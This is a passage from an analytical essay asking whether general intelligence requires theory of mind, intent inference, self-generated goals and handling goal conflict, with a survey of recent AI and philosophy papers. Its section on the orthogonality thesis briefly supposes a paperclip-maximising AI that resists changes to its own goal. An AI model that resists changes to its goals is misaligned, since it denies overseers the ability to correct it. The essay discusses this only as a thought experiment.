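Most of these tests do not allow a compromise between goals. A reply cannot be both JSON and plain prose, and a coding agent either anonymises user records or does not. In the trading simulation, an agent could have divided its money between the two goals, but mixed strategies were "exceedingly rare" when Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal halfway through. However, the new prompt had cancelled the old goal, so the result does not show what these models would do with two goals that both still applied.

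Mixed results can also be mistaken for a compromise between goals. If ten runs have an average drift of 0.5, the agent may have split its money evenly every time, or it may have put everything into profit in five runs and everything into low emissions in the other five. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual runs. Even a mixed portfolio in a single run may not be a compromise. After a change of goal, some of Menon and colleagues' agents bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the old ones.

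There are better signs of compromise in conversation. In a study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some suggested other ways of staying safe. Those answers were both cautious and helpful, yet many tests would score them the same as a bare refusal. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) instead counts attempts to satisfy both sides separately from refusals.

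Researchers could learn more by giving an agent two goals of equal standing and a choice like the one between plans A, B and C, then gradually raising B's scores from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6). Neutral labels would keep the agent from simply picking the plan that sounded balanced. An agent that reliably chose B at (0.45, 0.45) could not be maximising a weighted sum of the stated scores. One that switched to B only above (0.5, 0.5) would be acting as if it weighted the goals equally, and one that never chose B might be following a strict priority.

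Choosing A would still not prove that the agent had dropped the goal of accuracy. To check, researchers could later offer it two equally fast plans, one more accurate than the other. An agent that still had this goal would choose the more accurate one, since it would lose no time by doing so, while an agent that had dropped the goal would choose at random. Researchers could also remove the time pressure and see whether the agent went back to correct its report, as the father might finish his after the play.

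An agent could fail these tests at different stages. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the handling of conflicting instructions into identifying them, working out which ones apply, and producing a response that follows those. An agent might miss the conflict, or it might correctly work out which instructions apply but write a response that doesn't follow them.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict which of the conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow with 97% accuracy from its activations just before the reply, compared with 80% from features of the prompt such as the type of instruction. On four of the conflicts, shifting the activations in a suitable direction raised compliance with the system instruction from 13% to 53%. The overruled instruction could therefore often still guide the reply, which is some evidence that the model had not discarded it. However,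 these were single replies about matters such as format and verb tense, and nobody has shown that the same holds for an agent that chose profit over lower emissions a hundred steps earlier.

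## Does general intelligence require these abilities?

A system's failures at understanding other minds or balancing goals count against its general intelligence only if general intelligence requires those abilities. An ability could be required by definition, as two wheels are for a bicycle, or needed in practice, as brakes are for most riders, although a track bike without them is still a bicycle. It could also be common but unnecessary, like a bicycle bell.

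People often confuse three claims about how an ability relates to general intelligence. The first is that the ability is part of what "general intelligence" means, so calling a system without it generally intelligent would be a contradiction. The second is that a system needs the ability in practice to do the work that people do. The third is that the ability merely accompanies intelligence in people because of how they evolved and grew up.

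People are the only example of general intelligence available for study, as Bakshi (2026) points out in *What General Intelligence Requires*, so a property that merely accompanies human intelligence can easily be mistaken for a requirement. Bakshi proposes asking whether a system that lacked a given property would fail across some substantial class of domains.

### Are they part of the definition?

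Thinkers who disagree completely about AI can still leave all four abilities out of their definitions of intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that AI only simulates intelligence. Feser separates the essence of a thing from the features that follow from it. For example, water is clear because of its chemical composition, but being clear is not what makes it water. Feser says the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. Understanding people and choosing goals would presumably follow from this essence, as Feser says mathematics and science do.

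Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, holds that intelligence is computation and that every physical system has some of it. Choi's definition compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce with the length of the system's description, and does not mention minds or goals.

If general intelligence means competence across the broad range of cognitive tasks people can do, the four abilities matter because some of those tasks depend on them. This definition does not specify how many of the tasks a system can be unable to do and still qualify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any way of weighing one kind of task against another would be arbitrary. People cannot communicate with dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nobody concludes that they lack general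 intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors few people would make, but say that such errors do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence.

This argument is persuasive for isolated errors, such as a wrong answer about a transparent bag of popcorn, but less so for a complete inability to understand other people, because so much human thinking is about other people. The seriousness of that gap would depend on what the system could not do.

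### What would fail without them?

The table gives examples of work that depends on each ability and of how somebody else could make up for its absence.

| Ability | Work that depends on it | What a person could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Negotiating a contract, teaching a class | Tell the system what everyone involved knows and wants |
| Intent inference | Almost any job for a client or manager | Write complete instructions |
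| Generating goals | Running a project when circumstances change | Set each new goal as the need arises |
| Handling goal conflict | Deciding which of two patients to treat first | Rank the goals in advance |

Each remedy in the last column depends on a person who has the ability the system lacks. The system could do the work with that person but not alone.

Of the three abilities, inferring intent is the most plausible practical requirement, because nearly all work for other people begins with an incomplete request. A person could in theory spell everything out, but a manager who had to list every unstated rule about a spreadsheet might save no effort by having someone else edit it.

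Whether general intelligence requires self-generated goals depends on the kind of goal. An agent must choose its own intermediate goals to complete a long project, but it is much harder to name a job that requires a final goal nobody assigned. Even a scientist who picks an original research question may do so because an employer wants new discoveries.

Goal conflict should also be divided into weighing competing needs and feeling torn between them. A system that replaced a nurse with two patients and one free bed would have to weigh one patient's need against the other's, but it would not have to feel torn. A system that maximised a single number could make every decision correctly if the number reflected the right trade-off each time. But nobody can write down all those trade-offs beforehand, so the system needs some way to judge new ones. The struggle people feel between competing wants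 may just accompany this judgement in creatures with many separate drives.

### An oracle that answers only when asked

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each.

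Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, explains that Chen and colleagues assess models as people assess one another, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. The evidence comes in three tiers, the lowest of which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make and no one is expected to make. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers.

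They then reject several supposed requirements, including autonomy, as things that people merely happen to have. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the passage on autonomy, in which they grant that models do not form independent goals or act unprompted but hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

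Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thought this was too hasty. Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply what it learns in one field to another and, in unfamiliar situations, set itself new goals and adjust how it pursues them. On this view, a system that cannot form goals is not generally intelligent, even if its answers are good.

Suppose a charity sends a relief coordinator to deliver food to a flooded village. When she arrives, the villagers have plenty of food, but the flood has contaminated their well. A competent coordinator will try to get them clean water, although nobody told her to. If her office had asked an oracle for the fastest route to the village, the oracle would have given an excellent route and nothing more. But if she described the situation and asked what to do next, a good oracle would tell her to get clean water. It would have worked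 out the new goal in response to her question.

The oracle comparison is therefore an argument against requiring initiative, but not against Conner's requirement that a system be able to form goals. An oracle that knew a great deal of physics but had no idea what to aim for once the well was contaminated would fail at something most adults can do. The coordinator also had to notice that the situation had changed. If an oracle depends on other people to notice such changes, those people supply some of the intelligence needed to adapt.

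Conner's requirement is more modest than it may sound, however. Clean water, like the food, keeps the villagers alive. Adapting to a new situation usually means choosing new steps towards an existing goal, which many AI agents can already do. It does not usually require a goal that nobody assigned, like the retired teacher's map of birds' nests.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the original definitions of AGI included autonomous goal-directed behaviour, whereas current models lack persistent goals and rely on people to formulate their tasks. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition, among others, but it requires an agent to pursue goals, not to invent them.

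Another objection is that people who call current models AGI confuse competence with agency. *Six misconceptions about large language models* makes this objection to those who treat broad task performance as evidence of agency, experience or human-like understanding. Chen and colleagues do not make this mistake about agency, since they say that models have general intelligence but lack autonomy.

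Some of the disagreement may be about personhood rather than intelligence. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) lists agency, theory of mind and self-awareness as necessary conditions for being a person. A critic who feels that an oracle lacks something important could be right that it is not a person, even if it is intelligent.

### The case for agency

The most direct argument that intelligence needs agency comes from Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*. They define the three properties as follows:

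- **Autonomous.** The agent prefers some states of the world to others and chooses its actions accordingly. An agent that acts at random is not autonomous.
- **Cognitive.** Some of its thinking, such as planning or remembering, is independent of what it is sensing at the moment. A thermostat just reacts to the temperature.
- **Intentional.** It can connect its internal representations to things in the world. Kugele and Franklin deny this of BERT, a 2018 language model, because it had learned only from text. They say it would also need something like images or sounds, which many newer models can process.

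They describe autonomy as pursuing one's "own agenda", which sounds like it requires self-generated goals. Yet they count ordinary reinforcement learners as autonomous, even though an engineer normally writes the reward these systems learn to maximise. If their argument works, it shows that a general intelligence must have goals that guide its actions, but not that the goals must originate with the system.

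The argument rests on what happens when people partly lose each property. Kugele and Franklin link reduced autonomy to loss of interest in activities, inability to focus and involuntary movements, and they infer that a complete lack of autonomy would be incompatible with general intelligence. Losing a part can ruin a system built around it, but that doesn't show that every system needs the part. For example, an airliner would probably crash if it lost its tail, but flying-wing aircraft are designed to fly without one.

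Some patients also provide evidence against the inference. In 1984, the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three people with damage to the basal ganglia. Left alone, they did almost nothing all day, but their intellectual abilities were largely normal when they were given questions or tasks, so they come close to being human oracles. However, they had spent years exploring the world on their own initiative before the damage, so their cases suggest that intelligence can survive the loss of initiative, not that it could develop without it. Language models have not explored the world this way, but they learned from text written by people who have.

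Enactive theories of mind trace thinking to the activity by which a living thing keeps itself alive. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will die without food. A robot that seeks sugar has nothing comparable at stake, so on this view the goal belongs to its designer. Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow and general intelligence*, report that many of their group trace the general scope of human intelligence to the need to maintain homeostasis, the stable internal conditions a body needs. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a related distinction between working independently and being autonomous. A flight controller may be extremely effective and reliable, but the paper does not count this as genuine agency.

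If these theories are about what the word "intelligence" means, no test result could count against them, and they do not predict that a system will fail at any particular task. If they instead predict that only something with a body to keep alive will learn to cope with a wide range of problems, language models are evidence against them, because these models already do a wide range of cognitive work without a body to maintain. Language models are weaker evidence about physical skills, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

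Some accounts of agency are less demanding. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that skilled action depends on intention, which involves representing oneself as doing one thing in order to achieve another. The commenter sees no barrier in principle to an AI system doing this, and thinks the question can be settled without deciding whether the system is conscious. An agent that searches for flights in order to book a holiday might qualify.

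### Could a capable system have no goals at all?

People who doubt that intelligence requires human-like motives often cite the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

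The thesis is about agents that have goals, so it cannot show that intelligence is possible without them. It does count against the idea that intelligence requires self-generated final goals. The paperclip machine could plan, run experiments and negotiate with people without adopting a new final goal. It would have a reason not to adopt one, because it would make fewer paperclips if its goal changed. Critics reply that a truly intelligent being would reflect on such a pointless goal and drop it. They would need to explain what mistake the machine had made, since it could know every fact about paperclips and people and still have the same goal.

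*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system with no goals, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. For example, a researcher could ask which experiment would best distinguish two theories of a disease, and the system would answer without having a goal of curing it. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system would not need to be an agent itself to predict how people and AI agents will behave.

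If they are right, a system could have theory of mind, and so understand what people want, without generating goals of its own. But their paper sets out a research plan, so it is not yet evidence that such a system would match an agent at science. They also accept that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". For example, Scientist AI could predict how a company's customers would react to a price rise, but it could not run the company.

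A system that only answers questions may be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query Scientist AI every morning for the action most likely to increase a company's profits, take that action and report the result. The combined system would be an agent, and nearly all its intelligence would come from Scientist AI. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that autonomy adds little to intelligence. It also helps explain why Bengio and colleagues devote so much of their plan to preventing agency from emerging.

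### Social minds and asocial problem solvers

Theory of mind might be essential for a different reason. Human intelligence may exist because of it. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey observed that apes can solve laboratory problems much harder than any they seem to face in the wild. Gorillas live among plentiful food and have few predators. Humphrey proposed that the hard problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes. Like a chess player, an animal in a group has to predict what others will do, allow for their reactions to its own behaviour and change its plans as they change theirs.

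The evidence for this social intelligence hypothesis is mixed. Robin Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex (the brain's outer part) relative to the rest of the brain. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues analysed more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Results reported by Esther Herrmann and colleagues in 2007 fit Humphrey's idea better. Two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better on social ones, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

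Even if Humphrey was right, the origin of an ability does not show what the ability requires now. Feathers probably evolved before flight, perhaps for warmth, but flight does not depend on a need for warmth. Similarly, social life may have produced intelligence in primates, and another process, such as training on text, may produce it in machines.

Bakshi draws on a related theory by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that the unit of human intelligence is a "collective brain". People learn so accurately from one another that knowledge builds up over generations, and no isolated genius could have invented modern engineering. Human intelligence as it exists therefore depends on other people. But a learner could get much of that knowledge from books without being good at working out what the writers believed.

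A system trained only on mathematics, physics and chemistry might design bridges and drugs better than any person, yet have no social understanding and be unable to tell that a customer was joking. It could be called intelligent without contradiction. But it could not teach, manage, nurse or represent a client in court, so it would lack competence across much of what people do. By Bakshi's test, theory of mind would therefore count as a requirement for general intelligence.

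The engineers could then give the system a million hours of film and ask it to predict what the people would do next. A system good at learning unfamiliar subjects should gradually discover that people act on what they believe, even when it is false. If it did, that would suggest that general intelligence produces theory of mind when it has enough evidence about people, and that theory of mind is not a separate requirement. If its predictions never improved, there would be reason to doubt that its ability to learn was general. Sahin and colleagues' finding that a language model handles outdated beliefs and outdated computer records with largely the same components is consistent with theory of mind developing from general learning, although that model had learned from text that contained a great deal about people.

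### Does it matter how a system produces its answers?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It answers by looking up the conversation so far. It would pass every false-belief test that fitted within that length and respond well to any vague request. In an objection to the *Nature* argument at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin said that nobody would call such a machine in the least intelligent.

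Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, a position that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls psychologism. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) acknowledges that this objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour, including most intelligence tests.

Nobody could build Blockhead. Choi considers conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰ of these, or 10⁴⁰⁰, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing a reply of about 1,300 bits for each conversation would take roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system as the logarithm of N, the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by C, the length of its description:

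$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log_2 N}{C} \approx \frac{1{,}300}{10^{403}} \approx 10^{-400}$$

A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough to store about 12 billion such replies, which is a negligible fraction of 10⁴⁰⁰. If the model responds sensibly to most of the conversations people try, then unlike Blockhead, it must be working out its replies from something far more compact than a list, though it may still rely on shortcuts.

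Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and argue that the only way to explain how a compact program could converse like a person is that it has abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Scott Aaronson discusses this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) but is reluctant to endorse it. It would mean that two programs could behave identically, but only one would have a mind because it was more efficient.

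Maudlin answers that the size of the table is irrelevant because the example makes a conceptual point. That point is correct, since the right behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. But Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system of practical size can produce good answers. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how reliable behaviour is as evidence. Maudlin compares the problem to judging whether fruit is real. A quick look is enough in an ordinary shop, but not if the shopper knows that skilled imitators have been at work. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to design a system to produce human-like language and then treat that language as proof of thought. This is a serious problem for the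 Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It is a smaller problem for tasks whose results can be checked independently. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or does not. Similarly, a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid.

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that intelligence is the only available explanation of what people do, because nobody fully understands how the human mind works. Engineers do know that language models work by statistically optimised token prediction, and Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of the models' behaviour. On this view, to establish that a system is AGI, someone would have to show that its known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

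No computer program could ever meet that standard, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does. Vannacci nevertheless says that AGI is not impossible in principle. People would also stop counting as intelligent under this standard once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. "Token prediction" describes the task a model performs, not how it performs it. Prakash and colleagues had to trace a model's activations step by step to learn how it inferred what Carla believed was in her cup.

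Mechanisms matter when they affect what a system will do next. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. This did not show that the pigeons could use the concept of a person for anything else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a comparison in which language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria. When there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

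In that case, the difference in method affected behaviour when somebody asked about harder examples. A difference that never affected any task would not matter to competence, but it might matter to whether a system understands anything or deserves moral concern. For theory of mind, researchers could identify how a model tracks a character's beliefs, predict which kind of story would make that method fail, and test the model on such a story.
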